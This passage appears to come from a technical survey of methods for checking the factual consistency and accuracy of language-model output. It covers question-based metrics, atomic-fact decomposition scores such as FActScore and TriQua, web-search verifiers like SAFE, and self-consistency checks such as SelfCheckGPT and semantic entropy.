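Questions generated from one-sentence summaries very often repeated the summaries' errors. For the inconsistent BBC summaries in CLIFF, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions contained at least one word from an extrinsic error, and another 6.0% contained words from intrinsic errors only. For QuestEval, whose questions are shorter, the figures were 44.8% and 3.6%. In the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries, an error in one sentence often doesn't affect questions about the others. For those summaries, 11.1% of QAFactEval's questions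 contained words from an extrinsic error, and 34.2% contained words from intrinsic errors only.

The evidence that these errors cause the poor location results is mixed. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of correct phrases when the question had no inherited error, but only 65.4% when it had an extrinsic one. On the BBC summaries in CLIFF, the figures were 65.4% and 63.8%, so something else must explain most of the mistakes there. The comparison also isn't controlled, because questions without inherited errors come largely from consistent summaries, which may be easier to check for other reasons.

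### Short and long questions

Shorter questions copy fewer errors from the summary. "When was work paused?" leaves out the injured worker and gets the right answer, August. But a short question can be ambiguous. In another example from the study, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, but the article also reports it in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If the answering model responds to "Where was there heavy rain?" with only those two counties, the metric marks "Cambridgeshire" as wrong. Adding detail to the question would prevent this, but that detail would come from the summary and may be false.

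Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would solve the problem by writing 2,186 questions themselves, for 793 phrases in 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase they wrote the shortest question that a reader of the summary could answer unambiguously, the longest reasonable one and, where possible, some in between. In one summary, the government had given £3m towards plans for a new hospital in Somerset. The shortest question about the hospital was "What does the plan propose to build?", and the longest also included the money and who gave it.

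They then replaced QAFactEval's automatic questions with these. None of the three lengths located errors better than the automatic questions did. Results improved significantly only when the researchers used the correct labels to pick the best question for each phrase, which nobody could do in practice. They conclude that most phrases have a suitable question length, but that there is no way to know it in advance. Using the labels to pick the best of several noisy scores would improve the results even if length made no difference, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

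The experiment shows that better question writing alone would not have fixed QAFactEval. It is weaker evidence about better answering, because it kept the same answering model. The researchers considered having people answer the questions too, but decided the task was ill-defined when a question contained an extrinsic error.

### Is a good question metric an entailment check?

Kamoi and colleagues recommend that designers use entailment instead of question answering. They start from Fabbri and colleagues' finding that long questions give the best verdicts on whole summaries. A long question and its answer together contain nearly everything in the sentence. For example, "When was work paused after a flood injured a worker?" with the answer "August" leaves out nothing. Checking whether the source document supports that pair is almost the same as checking whether it entails the sentence. The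 question-answering metric also has to compare two answers, which adds another chance of error. Its one apparent advantage was that it could locate errors, but the test showed that it does this badly.

The usual reply is that question-answering and entailment metrics complement each other. Fabbri and colleagues got better verdicts by combining them. *TRUE* (2022), which compared metrics on many datasets, also suggests that they are complementary. Entailment models outperformed the other approaches on six datasets, but no method was best on every dataset.

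Both positions can be right, because these results concern verdicts on whole texts, while the recommendation rests mainly on locating errors. A gain from combining two metrics shows only that they make different mistakes, which doesn't mean that question answering measures something entailment can't. Some of the gain may have come from the entailment metric comparing single sentences while the answering model had access to the whole article.

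A later method separates the two parts of the argument. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, kept the questions but stopped answering them from the source. Their parser splits a sentence into very small question-answer pairs, each linking one verb or event noun to one of its participants or circumstances. A person or a model then decides whether the source entails each pair. For the second bridge sentence, the pairs would include these:

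- What was paused? Work.
- When was something paused? In August.
- What injured someone? A flood.
- Who did something injure? A worker.

The source supports the first two but not the last two, so the error is at "injured". The questions use words like "someone" and "something" instead of details from the text, so they carry over far less from it.

Cattan and colleagues show the difference with a summary that says a man died of measles, although the article leaves the cause of death open. An older question-answering metric used the question "Who died of measles?" to check the phrase "a man" and marked the phrase as wrong. It rejected four of the five phrases it checked. With the smaller question-answer pairs, 7 of 12 were supported, including the one stating that a man died. Across their dataset, 27% of the verbs and event nouns had both supported and unsupported pairs, which a single verdict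 would not have separated.

People also judged which of two summaries of the same article was more consistent. Across 37 such comparisons, scores based on human verdicts for each pair correlated at 0.73 with these preferences, compared with 0.2 for the older question metric. When GPT-4o gave the verdicts instead, the correlation was 0.54. On 16 comparisons of biographies, the older metric had the higher correlation (0.81 against 0.71), but 16 comparisons are too few to rank the two methods.

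These results support the case for entailment, since the improved method drops the answering step. But the questions may still be useful. When a small model rewrote the question-answer pairs as plain statements ("John ate something"), the balanced accuracy of another language model on CLIFF fell from 70.0% to 63.7%. Bad rewriting could explain part of the drop. Cattan and colleagues think the question format also helps, because it shows the model exactly which relation to check.

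### What stronger language models change

The metrics in the 2022 study used small models, and some of their problems should now be easy to avoid. A large language model can list every place with heavy rain, or answer an unambiguous yes/no question such as "Was there heavy rain in Cambridgeshire?" It can also generate questions about verbs, which the older metrics never did, such as "Did the town council reject a new bridge?"

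Wrong numbers should also be easy to catch, because they usually appear in noun phrases. They still occur in current summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that a Claude model described a paper as using eight metrics when it used seven. A question would probably catch this error if a language model compared the answers, but a comparison based on word overlap could miss it, as it does the difference between "a new school" and "a new bridge".

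Coverage depends on how many questions the model generates. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries in CLIFF contain 15.3 noun phrases and names on average, while LongSumEval generates 4 to 10 questions per summary. A stronger model may generate better questions, but so few questions can't cover everything.

Inherited errors remain because they are in the question before any model answers it. A strong model could explain the problem, for example by replying that work was paused in August but nobody was hurt. A metric could use this explanation to locate the error, instead of just scoring the question 0, but only if the model notices the false premise. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models handle simple false premises easily but struggle when they have to connect several facts to see the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail on unanswerable questions. Weak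 checking of premises also makes answers to ordinary questions worse, according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026). Most questions about a good summary are ordinary, so weak premise checking could cause more false alarms in a consistency check.

Negation is still difficult for models released in 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a word such as "not". Each model repeated its original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

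A question-answering metric could miss a serious error if the model answering the questions overlooks the word "not". Suppose the source says that the town council approved a new bridge, but the generated text says that it did not. If the metric asks "What did the town council not approve?", a model that overlooks "not" will answer "a new bridge" from the source. That matches the answer from the generated text, so the false statement gets full marks. Asking "Did the town council approve a new bridge?" avoids the problem. Many of the questions that Yoon and colleagues used tested facts from memory, so models may make this mistake less often when they are given a document.

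Other kinds of metric can also mishandle negation. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o reword summaries with negations that left the meaning unchanged, so the scores should have stayed the same. The scores from MiniCheck, a fact-checking classifier, barely moved under other edits but were less stable under this one, especially in legal texts. Two entailment metrics were also somewhat affected.

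Language models can have difficulty with errors in verbs even when they judge a text without using questions. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into otherwise correct texts and asked models to name the type of error. GPT-5 correctly named the type for 63.5% of the predicate errors, and GPT-4.1 did so for 85.9%. These figures may understate how many errors the models detected, because a model could notice an error but name the wrong type.

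Some of those predicate errors presented a forecast as a fact, as when a summary says "The company grew" but the source says that the company forecast growth. Questions about noun phrases are poorly suited to catching these errors. If the source says the flood may delay the opening and the summary says it will, the question "What will the flood delay?" gets the answer "the opening" from both.

Current models often drop hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. In one case, a report listed lung disease as one possible explanation for the scan findings, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. The expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of outputs, depending on the model and task, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. These figures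 include slight changes, and people often disagreed about which of two texts sounded more certain (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). Belem and colleagues treat certainty as separate from factuality, but under the strict definition of consistency, a source that says "may" does not support a summary that says "will". To catch the change, a metric needs a question about how certain the source is, such as "Is it certain that the flood will delay the opening?"

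## Splitting text into atomic facts

The second family of methods drops the questions. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and a verifier decides whether the source document supports each one. Researchers call the splitting step decomposition. The generated text about the bridge might become these five facts:

| Atomic fact | Supported by the source document? |
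|---|---|
| The town council approved a new bridge. | Yes |
| The council approved the bridge in March. | Yes |
| Work was paused in August. | Yes |
| Work was paused after a flood. | Yes |
| A flood injured a worker. | No |

Factual precision is the share of facts that the evidence supports, here four out of five, or 0.8. Comparing whole sentences gave the same text a score of about 0.5. The list of facts also shows where the error is.

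### FActScore

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that most later ones follow. It was new in using a language model to split long chatbot answers into atomic facts, though people who graded summaries by hand had used similar units since 2004. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts.

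The test asks a model to write a person's biography and checks the result against Wikipedia. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. For a biography y and a knowledge source C, the score is:

> f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count. Wikipedia serves as the source document, so a true statement missing from it counts as unsupported. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people and found support for three.

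The first scores came from human annotation. Min and colleagues picked 183 people of varying fame and nationality and requested a biography of each from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. Excluding refusals, this produced 505 biographies. InstructGPT drafted a list of facts for each sentence, and annotators corrected the drafts, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Professional fact-checkers then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography.

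| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

All three systems are long obsolete, so these scores are less interesting than two patterns in the results. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, and PerplexityAI's fell by half, although it could look people up. Facts near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than those near the beginning.

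The third label, irrelevant, covers facts that are off topic and facts that depend on an earlier false one, such as the statement that a program is a TV show when the person never appeared in it. Irrelevant facts count against the score. PerplexityAI often copied unrelated search results, and without its irrelevant facts it would have scored about 85% instead of 71.5%.

Since $4 per biography is too much for routine testing, Min and colleagues also automated the process:

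1. A program splits the biography into sentences.
2. InstructGPT breaks each sentence into atomic facts, following worked examples in its prompt.
3. A retrieval program picks the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
4. A language model reads the passages and answers whether the fact is true or false.
5. The share of facts marked true is the score.

One version adds a second test, which hides each word of the fact in turn and uses Wikipedia's text to estimate how likely that word is. A fact must pass both tests. The table shows by how many points each version's score differed from the human score.

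| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA 7B with the hidden-word test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

Min and colleagues report an error of under 2 points, but only for the best verifier for each system, which can't be identified without human labels. The error can also be small because mistakes cancel out. ChatGPT was better than LLaMA with the hidden-word test at spotting individual unsupported facts (an F1 of 80.2 against 70.5 on biographies ChatGPT wrote), but most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected, so its totals were too high.

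They also tried turning each fact into a question and comparing answers, as the older metrics do. With LLaMA as the verifier, this lowered the F1 for InstructGPT's biographies from 78.9 to 65.3. For the correct fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and the answer from Wikipedia was "Vice President". He was both, but the metric counted the two answers as a mismatch. This agrees with Kamoi and colleagues' advice to check statements directly.

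### How finely to split

Five is not the only possible number of facts for the bridge text. A finer list could separate the bridge from its being new, the pause from its month, and the injury from its cause:

- The town council approved a bridge.
- The bridge is new.
- The approval was in March.
- Work was paused.
- The pause was in August.
- The pause came after a flood.
- A worker was injured.
- The flood caused the injury.

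The source supports six of these eight, so precision is now 0.75. The text hasn't changed, but its one error counts twice.

The choice of unit makes a large difference to scores on real answers too. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded the same biographies claim by claim and sentence by sentence. For GPT-4o, 79.2% of the claims were correct, compared with 53.2% of the sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 72.3% and 46.2%. Part of the gap may exist because they removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.

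Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested different splitters with the same verifier on the same 6,000 biographies, which twelve models had written and Min and colleagues had released. To compare the splitters themselves, they introduced DecompScore, the average number of supported facts per biography. It uses the same kind of verifier as FActScore but checks each fact against the sentence it was split from. The five-fact list for the bridge text would get a DecompScore of 5 because the text states all five facts, even "A flood injured a worker".

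| Splitter | Facts per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an entailment dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Grammar-based program, with a model to tidy its output | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| New prompt by Wanner and colleagues | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |

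The scores span 11 points, mostly because of the grammar-based program, which produced some very odd facts. The other splitters are within 2.3 points of each other. That difference is small enough for a rough estimate of a model's accuracy, but it can matter when comparing two models with close scores. The choice of splitter can even change which model scores higher. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with FActScore's own splitter (55.9% against 52.2%) but lower with the grammar-based one (35.6% against 36.8%).

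The new prompt has the highest DecompScore. It draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the theory that complex facts are built from simple ones, each about a property of one thing or a relation between things. Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand on this principle and drew the prompt's examples from them. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction, because two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced nearly the same lists of facts.

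One weakness of DecompScore is that it rewards long lists. Adding "The council gave its approval to the bridge" would raise the score without adding any information. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal DecompScore for a given text, and they also read the lists to see whether the facts were small and covered the sentence. In the table, the shortest and longest lists led to the same FActScore of 33.0%, so two splitters can produce matching scores even when the facts being checked are very different.

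Facts in a list often overlap. In one example in FActScore's prompt, an actor "appeared in small and supporting roles", and the next fact repeats this and adds "throughout the 1990s". If he never had such roles, both facts are false. The five-fact list above has the same problem. If the council had rejected the bridge, the first two facts would both be false, although March might still be the right month.

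Very small facts can also be harder to verify than the sentence they came from. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a correct summary sentence that an NLI model accepted as a whole. Splitting it produced the fact "The tweet was about a rocket landing", whose highest entailment score against any sentence in the article was 0.33. The FIZZ metric scores a summary by its lowest-scoring fact, so this one fact was enough to fail the summary.

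Small facts also make poor questions, as the one about Samuel Oboh did. Bouchard and colleagues found the same problem with "Katherine Ryan was an actor", because she has four other professions and a question about her profession could be answered with any of them. The full sentence listed all five, so a question about it would have one complete answer.

### How much context to restore

A fact taken out of its text may no longer make sense. For example, a reader can't tell from "Work was paused in August" what the work was. Decontextualization adds the missing information, giving "Work on the new bridge was paused in August."

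The simplest form is replacing pronouns with names. Yang and colleagues tested this on news summaries with human labels. When they replaced pronouns in both the facts and the articles, balanced accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.2%. The entailment score of one fact about the footballer Chris Gunter rose from 0.09 to 0.83 once the article used his name instead of "he".

Adding more context than a name to each fact is riskier, because it can copy one error into several facts. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) illustrate this in *DNDSCORE* with an invented biography that describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Without added context, the sentence splits into three facts: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false. With context added, the first becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential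 1930s director", and all three are false. Question-answering metrics inherit errors in a similar way.

Restoring the context before splitting causes the opposite problem. If this step inserts "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker" into every sentence, the splitter repeatedly extracts the fact that he is an American filmmaker. The fact is true, so each repetition raises the score.

Molecular Facts, a 2024 method by Gunjal and Durrett, is designed to add as little context to each fact as possible. As Wanner and colleagues describe it, the method first prompts a language model to identify what is ambiguous in a statement, such as which of several people with the same name it refers to. It then uses a second prompt to rewrite the statement and resolve only that ambiguity. For the bridge story, adding "on the new bridge" would be enough. Adding "which the town council approved in March" would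 not make the fact any clearer, and it would introduce another detail that could be wrong.

DnDScore keeps the fact short and gives the verifier the longer version as context, along with the evidence. The verifier judges only the short fact. In a generated biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the longer version of "He began his wrestling career" gave him a second name that belongs to another wrestler. The longer version failed when judged alone. The short fact passed with DnDScore, which is right because the wrong name is a separate error.

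Wanner and colleagues scored the same biographies in several ways:

| What the verifier judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short facts alone | 33.0% |
| Facts with context added after splitting | 46.0% |
| Short facts, with the original sentence as context | 41.5% |
| Short facts, with the longer version as context | 46.4% |
| Facts from sentences that already had context added, with those sentences as context | 61.5% |

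Adding context changed the score far more than changing the splitter did, but these biographies have no human labels, so we can't tell which score is closest to the truth. When one prompt produced both the short and the longer facts, showing the verifier the longer version changed 16.5% of the verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. Wanner and colleagues take this as a sign that context makes true facts easier to confirm, and many of the examples fit that explanation. Another possibility is that the verifier, a small model with 7 billion parameters, treated the context as evidence, even though the context comes from the text under test and usually repeats the fact being judged.

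In August 2026, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, proposed a different compromise. Their splitter writes each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches any time, place, cause or condition as a separate qualifier. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The verifier sees all of this together but marks which part is wrong. Each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, and repeated units count once:

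> TriQuaScore = (supported units) / (all units)

If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score 2/3, but a method that treats it as one claim would give it 0. The bridge text might be split into three triples, for the approval, the pause and the injury, and three qualifiers, for March, August and the flood that preceded the pause. Five of these six units are supported, so the text would score 0.83.

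Liu and colleagues compared each method's scores with human scores on the 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study. With Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, TriQua had a correlation of 0.893 and an average error of 8.2 points. RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, had a correlation of 0.892 and an error of 8.5 points, and VeriScore, which uses full sentences, had 0.878 and 9.0 points. TriQua had the smallest average error with all five models tested, so its advantage is probably real, but it is small. With a strong model, the biographies ranked in much the same order with three quite different kinds of unit. The qualifiers are perhaps most useful for showing a reader which detail to correct.

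### What counts as checkable

Some statements can't usefully be called true or false, and a splitter that turns them into facts causes problems for the verifier. Min and colleagues looked at 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that five were subjective. In one, the system had copied praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia, which gave it as a journalist's opinion, and presented it as its own statement.

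One solution is to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) does this by reading each sentence together with its neighbors, and it keeps details such as dates and places attached to the claims. Bouchard and colleagues instead split all of the text into claims, had a model label each one as objective or subjective, and dropped the subjective ones.

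Other systems also filter facts by relevance. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) compared AI answers to medical questions with expert reviews, and kept only facts that helped answer the question or gave necessary context. This makes sense for grading an answer but is less suitable for checking factual consistency, because asides need to be checked too.

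Any such filter can let errors through. If the generated text says that the flood did only minor damage, and the source mentions damage but not how much, the statement is an extrinsic error. If the splitter treats "minor" as an opinion and leaves it out, no later step can find the error, and the score goes up. Tests of a splitter should therefore also check what it leaves out. According to Liu and colleagues, Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify framework (2025) assesses whether the claims cover what the text contains, as well as whether the source text entails each claim and whether each claim can be understood alone.

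### Errors that the splitter adds

A language model asked to list the facts in a sentence sometimes adds claims that the sentence doesn't make. Yang and colleagues had a model split a sentence about a mass that had risen some 50 feet above sea level, and the output included "The mass is a noun". No news article would support that, so a correct summary would lose points for something it never stated. The grammar-based program that Wanner and colleagues tested made stranger mistakes, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's education. The original sentences supported only 86% of its facts, compared with 94% to 98% for the other splitters.

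FIZZ, the metric by Yang and colleagues, filters out such additions before checking facts against the source document. An NLI model compares each fact with each sentence of the summary, and FIZZ keeps only facts that at least one sentence entails. On news summaries, the filter raised balanced accuracy from 67.4% to 71.0%. The whole gain came from the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 72.6%. On the one-sentence BBC summaries, it fell from 70.0% to 69.3%. The filter is especially important because FIZZ scores a summary by its lowest-scoring fact, so a single invented fact can make a good summary fail.

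Wanner and colleagues recommend the same kind of filter for FActScore. With FActScore's own splitter, the filter raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%, although it removed only about one fact per biography. Much of this gain probably comes from refusals. Their data still included answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", from which a splitter can only produce nonsense. ChatGPT had declined about 16% of the requests, and its score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, while the score of Alpaca 7B, which never declined, went from 36.9% to 36.8%.

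A splitter can also change how certain a claim is. If the generated text says that the flood may delay the opening, and the splitter writes "The flood will delay the opening", the verifier will reject a claim that the text didn't make. The reverse is worse because it hides an error. If the text says "will" where the source says "may", and the splitter writes "may", the verifier will miss the error. Splitting a sentence involves paraphrasing it, and Belem and colleagues found that language models often change the certainty of a statement when they paraphrase it.

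Splitting can drop numbers in the same way. Suppose a report gives a new barrier's reduction in flood damage as 40%, but the figure in the source is 4%. If the splitter writes only "The barrier cut flood damage", the source supports that statement, and the checker misses the tenfold error. This could matter a lot in medicine, where the size of an effect can decide whether a treatment is worth having.

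An entailment filter catches only some of these changes. "May" does not entail "will", so the filter would remove the fact that had become too strong. But "cut flood damage by 40%" entails "cut flood damage", and "will" normally entails "may", so the filter would keep the weakened facts. Finding them requires checking whether the list of facts still contains everything in the sentence.

### How well current splitters do

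Recent audits suggest that these errors are now uncommon. Jung and colleagues used a pipeline that splits each sentence, adds missing context, fills in missing comparisons and conditions, and removes irrelevant and repeated facts. GPT-5.1 did the first two steps and a smaller model did the rest, which reduced the cost from $0.35 to $0.13 per text. Two doctors checked 469 facts from 200 sentences drawn from AI answers and the expert reviews.

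| What the doctors checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Each fact is faithful to the text | 96.4% |
| Each fact is complete | 96.0% |
| The facts cover the whole sentence | 98.0% |
| The facts don't repeat each other | 90.5% |

The result is encouraging because these texts were full of hedges and comparisons, but the totals don't separate lost hedges from other faults. The totals also come from a careful pipeline with several rounds of correction, and a single prompt may do worse. Whether 96% is good enough depends on the scoring. A few bad facts hardly change an average, but they matter a great deal if one failed fact is enough to reject the whole text. If each of 20 facts has a 96.4% chance of being faithful and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are faithful is only about 48%.

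Liu and colleagues had two language models judge how well TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker split 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. The judges found that the original text entailed 98% to 99% of TriQua's facts, 96% to 97% of VeriScore's and 91% to 93% of RefChecker's. VeriScore's facts could most often be understood alone (97% to 98%, against 94% to 95% for TriQua's), but sometimes only because VeriScore had added context that the text didn't contain. On biographies, all three had entailment rates of about 99%, so biographies are probably too easy to show much difference between current splitters. The two judges agreed only moderately on which qualifiers TriQua had misused (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4).

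Good splitting doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. Liu and colleagues also took short claims that came with their evidence and compared splitting them with giving them to the verifier whole. With their largest Qwen model, checking whole claims gave an F1 of 86.2%, against 85.9% for splitting with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with RefChecker. With a smaller model, whole claims scored 87.6% and TriQua 83.5%. A claim passed only if all its parts did, so every extra part was another chance to reject a correct claim.

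## Checking each fact against evidence

After a splitter lists the atomic facts, a program searches for evidence on each one, and a verifier decides whether the evidence supports it. Four of the five facts in the bridge text are easy to confirm. The verdict on the other, "A flood injured a worker", depends on where the program searches and how the verifier treats a fact with no evidence either way.

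### Three kinds of evidence

A consistency check uses the source document as its evidence, so it can't show whether a fact is true. For example, if a worker broke an arm but the reporter missed it and left it out of the article, the check will reject a generated statement that mentions the injury.

Pages from an encyclopedia or the web are used to check whether a fact is correct, and they are the usual evidence when a chatbot writes an answer from memory, without a source document. Finding no support in them is a weaker sign of an error than finding none in a source document, because the search may have missed the right page. The pages can also be wrong.

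A checker can also work without documents by asking the model the same question several times. Details that change between answers were probably guesses. Details that stay the same can still be false, because the model may be repeating an error it learned in training.

### SAFE

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks long chatbot answers with Google Search. It splits the answer into atomic facts and then takes each fact through four steps:

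1. **Revise the fact.** A language model rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. "A flood injured a worker" might become "A flood injured a worker at the site of the town's new bridge."
2. **Test its relevance.** The model decides whether the fact has anything to do with the user's question. Irrelevant facts don't count towards the score.
3. **Search.** The model writes a query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, for up to five rounds.
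4. **Reach a verdict.** The model reasons about the results and labels the fact as supported or not supported.

The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of relevant ones. If a local newspaper had reported the worker's broken arm, SAFE could find the report and accept the fact, even though the source document contains "Nobody was hurt". The fact would be correct but inconsistent with the document, so SAFE is not suitable for checking a summary against its source.

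VeriScore's developers object that the relevance test also removes many claims that could be checked, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

Wei and colleagues found that SAFE matched the human labels from the FActScore study on 72% of the facts. They reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the annotators. But the annotators had worked only from Wikipedia, so some of the disagreements probably came from the difference in evidence rather than poor judgment.

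A later test gave the annotators full access to the internet. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people labelled 786 facts from biographies, and the majority vote served as the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues also tested their own method, BAFE, which first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, BAFE searches the web with a single query.

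| Method | Agreement with the human labels | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

The times are for checking facts one at a time, so running the checks in parallel would shorten them. SAFE did worse than BAFE despite making up to five searches per fact. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the extra searches returned the same results, and that short search snippets often lacked the context needed to judge a fact.

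These agreement rates may overstate how well the methods detect errors. GPT-4o's biographies in the same study had a factual precision of 90.5% to 94.5%. If the 786 facts were about as accurate, a checker that accepted every fact would agree with the annotators about as often as BAFE did. Balanced accuracy would show how many of the false facts each method caught.

Most of the cost of a web check can come from searching. *FIRE* (2024) compared SAFE with its own method, which alternates between searching and judging and stops once the model is confident of its verdict. With GPT-4o-mini, checking 559 claims with SAFE cost $0.43 for the language model and $2.93 for the searches, and took 4.25 hours. FIRE's method cost $0.14 for the model and $0.20 for the searches, and took 1.25 hours. With the larger GPT-4o, the two methods were about equally good at identifying false claims.

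Newer systems still search in several rounds. *SAGE* (Badshah et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes queries, summarizes what it finds and refines its next search. The paper reports "substantial to perfect agreement" between the agent's judgments and human evaluations of answers to questions, but judging an answer to one question is easier than checking every fact in a biography.

### Asking the model again

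In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales tested whether a model's own answers can replace outside evidence. They had GPT-3 write a passage about a person or concept, then generated 20 more passages from the same prompt with more randomness. For each sentence of the first passage, a language model judged whether each of the new passages supported it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score of sentence i is the average over the N new passages:

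> S(i) = (1/N) × Σ xₙ

If only 2 of 20 new passages supported a sentence, it would score 0.9 and the checker would flag it as a possible error. The comparison can also be made with an NLI model, with multiple-choice questions, or by counting how often each word recurs.

Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in 238 of GPT-3's passages and found 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate. The passages' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels when a language model made the comparisons, and 0.74 when an NLI model did. With 4 new passages instead of 20, the language model's correlation fell only slightly, to 0.76. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

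Different wording can make answers look less stable than they are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. In the simplest version of the method, p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the uncertainty is:

> semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

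One of their examples is a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten answers named KRAS G12C and three named KRAS G12D, the entropy would be 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If all ten named the same protein, the entropy would be 0, even if they were all wrong.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUC-ROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignores meaning. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim might answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. They state that the method doesn't guarantee factuality, because it can't detect errors that a model makes consistently.

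Such errors are common on some subjects. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several forms, for example with the options reordered. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, most wrong answers stayed the same across forms. TruthfulQA was also the only one of three main benchmarks where scores from a version of SelfCheckGPT did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

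Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. The results for SelfCheckGPT support a weaker conclusion, since its scores did separate right from wrong answers on the other two benchmarks. Unstable answers are useful evidence of error when a model guesses a lot, because guesses are often wrong. Instability is less useful for a model that repeats its mistakes, and more consistent models may do so more often. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on reworded versions of medical situations in which doctors had confirmed that language models make serious mistakes. The more self-consistent models repeated the known mistakes more often, although consistency didn't predict which mistakes a given model would repeat.

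According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a method called SAC3 rephrases the question and compares answers across models. Comparing models can expose an error that only one of them makes, but not a misconception they all share.

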